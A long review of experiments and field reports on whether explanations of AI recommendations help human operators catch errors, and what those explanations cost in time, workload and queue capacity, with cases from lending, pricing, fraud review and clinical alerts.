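Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that interrupt quick acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied three of them to AI advice. In the first, people gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change it. People who have already formed an opinion should notice when the AI disagrees and want to know why. The second design showed the suggestion and explanation only to people who clicked a button, and the third showed them to everyone after a 30-second wait.

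The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, which was missing from the on-screen ingredient list. Participants could spot the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

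| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. That drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, the forcing designs also caused some wrong overrides.

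The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than displays that showed the explanation immediately, and people who liked or trusted their display more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Waiting 30 seconds per case also adds more than eight hours over 1,000 cases. The experiment had no recommendation-only condition, so the benefit may come from forming an opinion first, whether or not people then read the explanation.

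Later results are mixed. In the skin-image experiments by Xu and colleagues, people who decided first did better on the images the AI got wrong. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

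People who answer a question before seeing an AI's advice may still abandon a right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Of 203 answers that were right before the AI gave wrong advice, 94 (46 percent) became wrong. Of 481 answers that were wrong before the AI gave right advice, 200 (42 percent) became right. People gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Adding questions that prompted them to reflect on the advice did not significantly improve accuracy. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse otherwise.

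### Explanations on request and for uncertain cases

Showing explanations only on request saves screen space and lets operators skip them if they aren't interested. In the meal experiment, this design did about as well as having people decide first, but it hid both the suggestion and the explanation until people clicked a button, so they had to think about the meal or ask for help. Many real tools would hide only the explanation. An operator could then accept the recommendation immediately, and the lending and pricing experiments suggest that about half of people would never click to see the explanation.

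An organisation could instead show explanations only when the model is uncertain. If operators weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, they should be more willing to read an explanation when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If a check always reveals the error and avoiding a mistake is worth 150 seconds of effort, a check is worth up to 45 seconds in an uncertain case, but only 7.5 seconds in any other. The drawback is that the other 40 errors would have no explanation, and operators may take its absence as a sign that the recommendation is correct.

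There is little direct evidence for this design. One display in *To Trust or to Think* always showed an explanation but added the AI's confidence only when it was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. A related design flags cases that deserve attention without recommending an action. Leaderonomics' *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with game players in which both these flags and signals that recommended an action were better than no AI. The recommendations replaced the players' own judgement, while the flags encouraged them to think harder.

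### Coarser scores

If operators are unlikely to study the details, an organisation can show them less. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact score, and others saw only whether it was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 percent. The researchers' theory predicted that 50 percent would be the best cut-off, because someone relying on the score alone should deny loans below it and approve loans above it.

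Less information can help because people misjudge scores near the cut-off. Suppose the score is the chance of repayment and loans above 50 should be approved, but a cautious specialist approves only those that score at least 60. They would wrongly deny a loan that scores 55. If the screen shows only "above 50", the specialist can't tell this loan from one that scores 90, and approves both.

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50 were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI. In a separate choice, more than half the specialists preferred an above-or-below signal or no AI to the exact score.

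This improves decisions by getting people to follow the model, not check it. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the score reflected, so they would have done best by always following the 50 percent cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the simpler signal closed 40 percent of the gap to ideal decisions, which implies that the specialists were still about 6 points less accurate than the cut-off alone. An operator with extra information needs the exact score. Information that lowers an applicant's chance of repayment by 20 points should change the decision at a score of 55 but not at 90, and the simpler display hides the difference between those scores.

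### Pay, blame and time

Operators may accept recommendations without reading the explanation because their employer gives them reason to. The cost-of-checking account treats overriding as free. If it has a cost k, such as a form to fill in or a supervisor's questions, the condition for a worthwhile check becomes

p × q × (b − k) > c

where p × q is the chance that a check reveals an error, b is the value of avoiding it and c is the effort of checking. In the original example, with one recommendation in five wrong, a check was worth up to 30 seconds. If each override costs the operator 60 seconds of trouble, it is worth only 18. Once k exceeds b, the operator has no reason to read any explanation, however short.

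A time target raises c instead, because every second spent on one case leaves less time for the rest. Managers can lower b if they question operators about overrides that turn out badly but blame the model for errors that operators accepted. This second effect is an inference, because none of the experiments above varied a penalty for overriding.

Experiments show that what people are paid for affects how they work with an AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), crowdworkers looked for fake reviews with an AI's advice. When they had more money to lose, they rejected wrong advice more often, whether or not they saw an explanation. Chan's bonus for loan repayments, by contrast, gave people a reason to avoid information that might lead them to a less profitable choice. Operators may check less when an organisation rewards only loan repayments or closed cases than when it rewards correct decisions.

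The evidence on responsibility is weaker. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18 percent fewer errors in documents and put more of the responsibility on the AI. But *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the overall differences as statistically insignificant. A big difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", and these managers may differ from others in many other ways.

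Accountability could also change what operators use explanations for. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where staff had to defend AI decisions they had not made and often did not understand. These staff have good reason to read an explanation, but they may be looking for something to tell a customer rather than checking for mistakes.

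### Experiments that would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be to log when operators open an explanation and how long they keep it open. An operator who closes a 200-word narrative after two seconds has not read it. A long viewing time proves less, since the operator may be looking at something else. The mouse clicks at MIT Solve were similarly hard to interpret. Researchers could also add a statement that clearly contradicts the case file to some explanations and count how many operators report it.

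Even when operators read explanations, the quality of those explanations may have little effect on their decisions. The fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues could tell that placebo explanations were poor, but decided much as they did with real ones.

Comparing operators who open explanations with those who don't would be misleading, because the more careful ones probably open more. A fairer method is to make the panel open by default in a random half of cases. The effect of the explanation in the cases where the default made the difference is then

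effect of opening = change in error detection rate / change in share of explanations opened

If the default raises the share of explanations opened from 45 to 95 percent and the error detection rate from 40 to 45 percent, the effect of opening an explanation is 5 / 50, or 10 percentage points. This assumes that the default changes decisions only by getting people to open the explanation.

Researchers could test whether operators ignore useful explanations for lack of motivation by randomising both who sees explanations and who is offered a bonus for correct decisions. Because a bonus may also make people study the case itself more carefully, researchers would need to compare its effect with and without explanations. Suppose the bonus raises error detection from 40 to 46 percent without explanations and from 40 to 58 percent with them. The extra 12 points would show that the explanations contained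 useful information that operators had not bothered to use. If the bonus helped both groups equally, as the results of *Raising the Stakes* suggest for fake reviews, better incentives would improve decisions without making the explanations any more useful.

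## What explanations cost in time and mental effort

Reading an explanation takes time whether or not it improves decisions, but an explanation can also save work. According to *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, information about why a machine did something can spare people guesswork, while long descriptions and complicated graphics give them more to process.

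The same display can make a task feel easier while making it take longer. Suppose a score breakdown takes 8 seconds to read and saves the analyst a 20-second search in one case out of four. The average case then takes 3 seconds longer, although the analyst may mainly remember the searches it saved. Similarly, the sleep specialists found explained predictions easier to validate but took about twice as long.

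### What people report

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations reduced the effort people reported. In an online study, 213 people used a simulated egg cooker with six settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature. An optimisation program recommended values that were slightly off, and people had five attempts to adjust them to get a soft-boiled egg. The explanations identified the settings to leave alone and gave guidance on tuning the others. They came as a chart, a list of rules or a short text, and the three formats worked about equally well.

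| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs cooked perfectly | 29% | 54% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Own performance (higher is better) | 37.4 | 54.4 |

The falls in mental demand and effort were statistically significant, but time pressure and the overall score on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not change significantly. The overall score may understate the drop in workload. NASA-TLX normally counts poor performance as load, but in this study a higher performance rating meant better performance. If the researchers averaged that rating in without reversing it, its 17-point rise would have offset most of the combined 20-point fall in the other three ratings.

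Everyone worked without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. These explanations also did much of the task for people by specifying what to change, which a score breakdown does not do for a fraud analyst.

Explanations that require input from operators can raise their workload. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 118 people used an AI's help to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Some first told the system which words they considered relevant, or criticised the words it had highlighted, and the system tailored its explanations to their answers. These people found the AI more useful than people with standard explanations did, but reported a higher overall workload. In a second experiment, with 161 people, a panel of similar users supplied the input instead. An organisation could likewise collect input once from a few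 experienced operators rather than from every operator.

Workload also depends on how much else is happening. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 78 online participants a 90-second recording of four drones on a search mission. The drones changed course by themselves, and the reasons appeared on screen. Median workload was 66.0 and 72.5 in the two recordings with one event, and 86.0, 84.5 and 74.0 in the three with two simultaneous events. In the recording that scored 74.0, participants didn't have to check the drones' video to understand what was going on.

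Every recording included some explanation, so these scores cannot separate the load caused by explanations from the load caused by events. Two recordings allow a closer comparison because both had two events but differed in how detailed the explanations were. With brief explanations, 64 percent of people understood both events, compared with 48 percent with detailed ones, while workload was almost the same (86.0 and 84.5). The 78 people were spread over five recordings, so a handful of them could account for the gap in understanding. One experienced drone researcher who watched all five recordings reported having time to read the details for only one drone.

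The best format may depend on the difficulty of the task. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chat assistant built on a language model. Participants reported less workload with the chat assistant, but this advantage shrank as tasks required them to combine more information. Accuracy with the assistant was higher than with the dashboard on the easiest task (93 against 86 percent) and about the same on the hardest (47 against 50 percent). The experiment compared ways of accessing data, not explanations, and the hardest task always came last. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that replacing a chart with a narrative will make complicated cases easier.

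### Displays that show how automation works

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often measure workload, speed and accuracy in the same experiment. They use the term "agent transparency" for how much a display reveals about what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 such experiments, most of them on military tasks. Greater transparency raised workload in only two. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text.

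In some of the experiments where people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, they made both kinds of decision more accurately when the system was more transparent. Some groups answered faster with greater transparency, one answered more slowly, and another showed little difference in response time.

The placement of information may matter as much as its amount. The review describes experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. When displays beside the equipment showed what the automation was doing, with spoken and visual updates, operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. In a later experiment, separate screens showed the activities of an agent that ran the whole plant. Reported workload did not change, but operators noticed fewer deviations in the process. The type of automation also differed between the experiments, so the separate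 screens may not be the only cause of the different results. A panel of reasons below a fraud score is more like the separate screens than the displays beside the equipment.

The review's findings on workload are encouraging, but 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. All 17 compared more transparency with less, and much of what the displays showed, such as a vehicle's remaining battery, was new information about the situation rather than an explanation of a recommendation.

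*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows that extra information can save effort. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from software that was right 75 percent of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to factors such as fuel and travel time. A fuller one added the software's calculations, which students would otherwise have had to do themselves, and showed how conditions would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students decided faster and more accurately, and reported lower workload.

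Workload can also fall because people agree with advice more readily. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their team's earlier experiments, transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong but also more inclined to agree, and most of the benefit came from accepting right advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* likewise reports faster correct decisions and lower workload with more transparency, but no change in how often people rejected wrong advice. It attributes the faster decisions and lower workload to icons and graphics, which are quicker to take in than the text used in many other experiments.

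Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effects of added information separately from those of the recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. More information made people faster and lowered their workload overall, but improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation.

Organisations sometimes need operators to put in more effort. Some of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw how confident the software was. When the software was less confident, they took longer, reported higher workload and rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. A manager who judged the display only by workload would count this extra caution as a fault.

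### When a visible model hides an unusual case

An explanation can also take attention away from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people online estimated the prices of New York flats. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same facts about each flat and a model's predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula. The shorter version of the formula used only floor area and number of bathrooms, adding $350,000 per bathroom, and the longer version used eight inputs.

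On ordinary flats, people who saw the short formula could predict the model's output better, but they followed it no more closely than people with an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. The formula badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with lower prices. A less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, produced no clear difference in how far people departed from the model.

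Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload was the reason, and that people busy with the formula failed to notice the odd mix of rooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the formula made no significant difference for them.

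These results are consistent with overload but don't establish it, because none of the experiments measured workload. If too much information were the problem, the eight-input formula should have done more harm than the shorter one, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistakes. The formula may instead have made the price look justified by showing how it was calculated.

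The warning is a remedy that takes little time under either explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag unusual cases and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. A flag that appears on one case in fifty and takes 5 seconds to read adds an average of 0.1 seconds per case.

### From seconds to queues

A few extra seconds per case can matter a great deal to a busy team. Utilisation, the share of operators' time that the work takes up, is

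utilisation = arrival rate × handling time / number of operators

Fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study averaged 51.3 seconds per purchase with the model's score alone and 67.3 seconds with a Shapley-value breakdown. At 51.3 seconds per case, a team of ten would be busy 80 percent of the time if about 561 cases arrived each hour. At 67.3 seconds, the same cases would need 105 percent of the team's time. The team would complete about 535 cases an hour, so the backlog would grow by about 210 cases every eight-hour shift for as long as cases kept arriving at that rate and nobody worked faster.

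The average for the three kinds of breakdown is 63.5 seconds, which puts the team at 99 percent. It can just keep up, but cases don't arrive at even intervals, and a team with almost no slack recovers very slowly from a busy spell. For one operator with random arrivals and highly variable handling times, a standard formula gives the average wait before a case is opened:

wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

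The wait is about three and a half minutes at 80 percent utilisation and 51.3 seconds per case, but nearly two hours at 99 percent and 63.5 seconds. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, but they still rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100 percent.

These handling times include an assumed ten minutes of a senior analyst's time per escalation, so the calculation treats first-line and senior analysts as one team. If senior analysts have their own queue, the first-line analysts' time has to exclude those minutes.

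| | Seconds with senior review | Utilisation of combined team | Seconds without senior review | Utilisation of first-line team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 51.3 | 80% | 38.1 | 80% |
| Shapley values | 67.3 | 105% | 48.1 | 101% |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 102% | 48.8 | 102% |
| LIME | 57.7 | 90% | 42.1 | 88% |
| Average of the three | 63.5 | 99% | 46.3 | 97% |

The result is similar either way, but the times come from only three analysts. The difference in time between the score alone and the three breakdowns combined had a p-value of 0.03, which implies a margin of error of about 11 seconds. The combined team's utilisation could therefore be anywhere from about 82 to 116 percent, even before allowing for differences between these analysts and others. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that some analysts checked the values in the explanations more carefully than they would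 have at work, which would exaggerate the extra time.

### What could win the time back

An explanation could make up for its reading time by reducing escalations. If an escalation takes ten minutes, an explanation that adds 10 seconds to every case must prevent one escalation in every 60 cases, a fall of 1.7 percentage points, to offset the added time. The analysts escalated only 2.2 percent of purchases when they saw the score alone, so a breakdown would have had to prevent about three quarters of those escalations. None of the breakdowns reduced escalations. Explanations could save more time where escalations are common.

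Practice could also help. Operators have to learn only once what the bars mean and which inputs tend to appear, but they must read each new explanation for as long as the panel remains in use. Suppose an explanation adds 10 seconds to each case at first, and that 7 of those seconds are due to unfamiliarity and halve every 200 cases. Learning would then take each operator about 34 minutes in total. At 450 cases a day, the remaining 3 seconds per case would add 22 minutes a day, and by the second day they would have taken more time than all the learning. Training can shorten the learning, but only a better display or fewer cases with explanations can reduce the reading time that remains.

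The fraud experiment provides little evidence that practice helped. Analysts took less time with the random placebo than with Shapley values, but the whole difference came from the ten minutes assumed for each escalation. Without that assumed time, they took 49.1 seconds with the placebo and 48.1 with Shapley values, so the difference doesn't suggest that they had learned to ignore explanations.

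The analysts' own accounts suggest that they may get faster for different reasons. One stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. Another read and double-checked them, and expected to get faster after coming to trust them more. Ignoring the explanations makes the panel pointless, while double-checking them less weakens oversight of the model. A fall in handling times over several months is therefore an improvement only if analysts still catch errors as well as before.

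Tedium may not fade with practice either. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students, at least five a week. The tutors found the load manageable, but after both six and twelve weeks they described the reading as repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because it seemed to have little to do with helping students. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting. The tutors were reading conversations rather than explanations of a score, but an operator who reads hundreds of similar narrative explanations a day could also tire of them.

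### Ordinary days and peaks

A team that keeps up with explanations on an average day can still fall behind at busy times. Suppose the team of ten is normally 70 percent busy when shown the score alone, and arrivals rise by 40 percent for three hours. Utilisation rises to 98 percent, and the team still keeps up. With explanations, each case takes 63.5 seconds and the team is normally 87 percent busy. The same rise in arrivals takes utilisation to 121 percent. About 360 cases pile up, and the team needs almost five hours at the normal arrival rate to clear them.

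The fraud analysts said that the required speed changes at times such as Black Friday, and one found the experiment much less stressful than real reviews because there were fewer purchases to review. A backlog won't grow forever, because operators will hurry, skip the explanations or work overtime, or managers will send fewer cases for review. A team could collapse the explanation panel during peaks and keep it open only for cases the model is unsure about. That would limit the backlog, but operators would have less help with the other cases when they have the least time to check them.

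### Data that would settle the point

No experiment described here measures how much time and effort explanations take after a team has used them for months in ordinary work. To find out, an organisation could randomly assign whole teams to see the score with or without explanations, and log handling times, escalations, senior reviewers' time and queue length for at least six months. Comparing the first month with the last would separate the effects of learning from lasting ones, and comparing busy hours with quiet ones would show whether the effects change under pressure. A short monthly questionnaire on workload could measure strain that the logs don't record. The organisation could also plant errors to test whether operators who work faster are still checking.

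The number of teams matters more than the number of cases. Suppose average handling times vary between teams with a standard deviation of 6 seconds. The organisation would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-second effect. If it records handling times for several months before the change and compares each team with its own past, the standard deviation might fall to 3 seconds, and six or seven teams in each group would be enough.

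## What organisations report from tools in use

Reports on tools in everyday use could show whether experimental results hold once operators have worked with a display for months or years. Few published reports can, because in most of them the organisation either introduced the explanation together with a new model or never changed it. The largest fall in overrides came from a simulation.

### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

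Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a new framework cut the override rate for AI diagnoses of heart and circulatory disease from 87.64 to 33.29 percent. For diagnoses with a confidence of 90 to 99 percent, the rate was 1.7 percent. They attribute these results to greater trust among clinicians, but no clinician accepted or overrode any diagnoses, because they used a formula to determine which ones counted as overrides.

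The researchers gave 6,689 old cases from a Boston hospital to Qwen 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model produced a diagnosis for each case and rated both its own confidence and the transparency of its reasoning. The framework then calculated

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

where similarity is how closely the diagnosis matches the one in the hospital's records, and length gives full marks to diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. A score below a threshold counted as an override.

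The weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of its own transparency. The table applies them to an invented diagnosis with a confidence of 0.75, a similarity of 0.4 and the maximum score for length.

| Model's rating of its transparency | Weights (confidence, similarity, length) | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.695 | 0.55 | Accept |
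| Moderate | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.670 | 0.65 | Accept |
| Low | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.70 | Override |

Yu and colleagues found an override rate of 73.9 percent for the least transparent diagnoses and 49.3 percent for moderately transparent ones. The same diagnosis can pass or fail depending on the model's self-rating. The researchers' choice of thresholds helped to produce the difference in override rates, so it isn't evidence of how clinicians respond to explanations.

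The initial override rate of 87.64 percent came from an earlier version of the framework. The researchers lowered it to 33.29 percent by repeatedly adjusting the settings and refining the model. Setting the threshold to zero would have reduced the override rate to zero without improving any diagnosis. A hospital also could not use this formula on new patients, because the similarity score requires a confirmed diagnosis for comparison.

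The 1.7 percent figure also does not match the paper's count of 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17 percent. Given the total number of overrides, this group can have had only about 40, so the percentage is probably right and the count a misprint. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the framework's overrides with those of physicians.

### Sales recommendations at LinkedIn

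The operators in LinkedIn's reports are representatives who sell its recruiting and other products to companies. Software called CrystalCandle, originally Intellige, takes the inputs that contributed most to a model's prediction and puts them into sentence templates. A representative might read that views per job advert rose from 200 to 300 in the last month. By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 representatives had access to recommendations of this kind.

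In *CrystalCandle*, Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021) compared these alerts with older ones that followed simple rules, such as flagging any customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10 percent. Representatives clicked on 5.9 percent of the new alerts and 2.4 percent of the old ones in one line of business, and on 2.3 and 1.7 percent in another. As in the Tapestry experiment, both the model and what people could understand about it changed. Representatives had to click to reach the full narrative, so a click may show interest in an alert but not that the narrative persuaded anyone.

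LinkedIn then ran a three-month randomised test. Each representative saw the new alerts for a random share of their accounts and no alerts for the rest.

| | With alerts | Without alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts: sales opportunities that succeeded | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job adverts: average spending per account | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiting tool: sales opportunities that succeeded | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
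| Recruiting tool: average spending per account | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

None of these differences is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The standard errors for spending on job adverts imply a much smaller p-value than the one in the paper, so either the standard errors or the p-value must be wrong. Even a clear gain would show only that an alert with a narrative is better than no alert. In a survey, ten representatives rated the helpfulness of the recommendations at 3.5 out of 5 on average.

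In *Unlocking Sales Growth*, Jena, Yang and Tan (2023) tested a later LinkedIn tool on a larger scale. The tool ranks existing customers by how much their spending is likely to rise or fall, and representatives can hover over an icon to read the reasons. Each representative saw scores for a random half of their accounts, which gave about 4,500 accounts in each group. After six months, renewal sales relative to target were 8.08 percent higher for the accounts with scores.

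This test had no recommendation-only condition either, so the scores alone may account for the gain. LinkedIn could have checked this by showing a score for every account and adding a narrative for a random half of the accounts.

The gain may also overstate the extra revenue. The tool helps representatives decide where to spend their time, and any time they moved to accounts with scores may have come from accounts without them. If every account would otherwise have reached 100 percent of its target, a shift to 104 percent in one half and 96 percent in the other would look like a gain of about 8 percent, although total sales had not changed. Randomising by representative would have reduced this problem, but Jena and colleagues worried that it would be unfair to representatives without scores, whose pay could suffer.

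In a separate, non-randomised comparison, 280 representatives who became regular users did 20.4 percent better than 596 colleagues who remained occasional users. The researchers matched the two groups on factors such as region, experience and account size, but people who start using a tool regularly may also be becoming more diligent in other ways. LinkedIn's results include no override rate, because the scores suggest which customers deserve attention and do not propose a single decision for the representative to accept or reject.

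### Price recommendations at Zara

Zara changed what its pricing tool displayed without changing how it calculated prices, so its records are better evidence of the effects of displays. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines the managers who set clearance prices for whole countries. Each week the tool recommended the prices it predicted would bring in the most revenue, and managers could override them. In the winter sale of 2010, managers overrode 39 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 53.6 percent in franchise countries.

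In many overrides, Zara's managers cut a price that the tool had recommended leaving unchanged. Before they had the tool, managers had aimed to clear their stock by the end of the sale, and they still overrode more often when stock was likely to be left over. Each additional price to set within a product group was associated with an override rate 2.6 percentage points higher in countries with Zara's own stores and 1.5 points lower in franchise countries. Some managers apparently coped with a heavier workload by returning to their old habits, and others by accepting more of the tool's recommendations.

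In 2011, Zara added a measure of clearance revenue to the screen, which had no significant effect on overrides. In 2012, it added the manager's figure from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to the change among managers of Zara's own stores. The previous year's figure let managers judge whether their current revenue was good or bad. Both additions gave managers feedback on results but did not explain why the tool had recommended a particular price.

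Every manager received the additions at the same time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores because only the latter had helped develop the interface. The estimate therefore also includes the effect of anything else that narrowed the difference between the two groups in 2012.

The managers who had followed the tool least showed the largest increase, becoming 15.3 points more likely to follow it, while those who had followed it most became 4.7 points less likely. Some of this difference would appear even without a new display, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to have more typical ones in the next. Zara had separate evidence that following the tool was worthwhile, since a 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

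### Alerts about trucks and patients

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied technicians at a large American truck fleet that in 2020 introduced AI alerts about engine breakdowns. Each alert identified the type of fault and its severity. The fleet did not vary the explanation, so the study measures the effect of adding a prediction.

Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after 36.6 percent of high-severity alerts. The rest were not necessarily wrong overrides. The study's figures imply that only about one in seven high-severity alerts coincided with a breakdown, although repairs may have prevented other breakdowns. Technicians also had to weigh the risk of a breakdown against the cost of a repair, which the tool did not factor in.

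Harris and Yellen estimated what technicians would have done without the alerts. They trained a model to reproduce the alerts from sensor data, then applied it to the months before technicians had the tool. In weeks when an alert would have appeared, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make a repair than in the week before. With real alerts, the increase was 26.3 points, so the alerts accounted for about 18 points. Other organisations could apply a model to old cases in the same way to find out how often operators disagreed with it before they could see its output.

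The researchers estimate that the alerts saved $240 to $480 per truck a year, mainly by helping technicians avoid unnecessary repairs. Neither repairs nor breakdowns changed significantly after the alerts were introduced, but the pandemic had begun in the meantime and the average repair bill had risen by $128, or about a fifth. The estimate allows for these higher costs. It also assumes that technicians knew nothing about the risk of a breakdown beyond the recorded data, which would be wrong if a driver had told them about a strange noise.

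*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' opinions of hospital alerts that come with explanations, but no records of use. The researchers showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will get worse and lists the three main factors behind each prediction. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. The researchers conclude that explanations help to establish trust at first but matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool.

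The prototype displayed reasons from two methods that sometimes disagreed. The disagreements bothered the clinicians little as long as the alert was accurate. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews cannot show whether reasons would help clinicians reject a false one. If explanations matter less as users gain experience, a short trial would overestimate their effect on established users.

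### Loan officers who could not override

Explanations can create work even when operators cannot override the system's decisions. For the banking part of the Harvard Business Review field study, researchers followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. A predictive system made every loan decision, and loan officers had to justify those decisions to customers. For each rejection, the system typically gave the officers a few bullet points.

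idw, a German science news service, describes an earlier study with 60 loan consultants who worked under the same restriction. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler explain that consultants had previously managed the whole loan process themselves, including the decision. They therefore had professional standards against which to judge the system's reasons.

At the bank in the six-year study, the system's reasons often did not match the customer's circumstances. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" when rejecting a customer who had a steady income and no open loans. An officer who noticed such a mismatch could have corrected an error if allowed to override the system. Officers did not have that power, so they could only look for something plausible to tell the customer.

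Many officers hid their confusion by giving familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or income limits tightened because of inflation, even when the system had rejected the loan for other reasons. Customers often left confused. Some noticed the officer's uncertainty when they asked questions, and some moved to another bank. A customer given a false reason may also spend months improving their credit history, only to be rejected again under the rule that actually applied.

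Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, in *‘Let Me Explain’*, call this behaviour masking. They identify three other ways experts present AI decisions to clients: showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Experts' authority with clients depended partly on whether the experts had opportunities to learn. The published accounts give no consultation times, so the amount of extra work is unknown. A bank could reduce this work by letting officers report reasons that don't fit the file, which would also send possible errors to someone able to correct them.

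### Why override rates fall for other reasons

Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable partly because override rates depend on who is working and which cases arrive. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians overrode 63.8 percent of 102,887 medication alerts in an emergency department. The rate was 64.2 percent for residents and 55.9 percent for faculty physicians. It was 57.1 percent for the most seriously ill patients and 68.6 percent for the least ill. If a hospital added explanations before a winter with sicker patients, its override rate could fall even if nobody read the explanations.

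Organisations also tend to redesign several things at once. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes predictions that appear as pop-ups, on dashboards, in ranked lists of patients or as messages to a team. A clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up, which leaves a record, but can ignore a dashboard without leaving one. A hospital that moved its alerts to a dashboard and added explanations could therefore log fewer overrides even if clinicians ignored more predictions.

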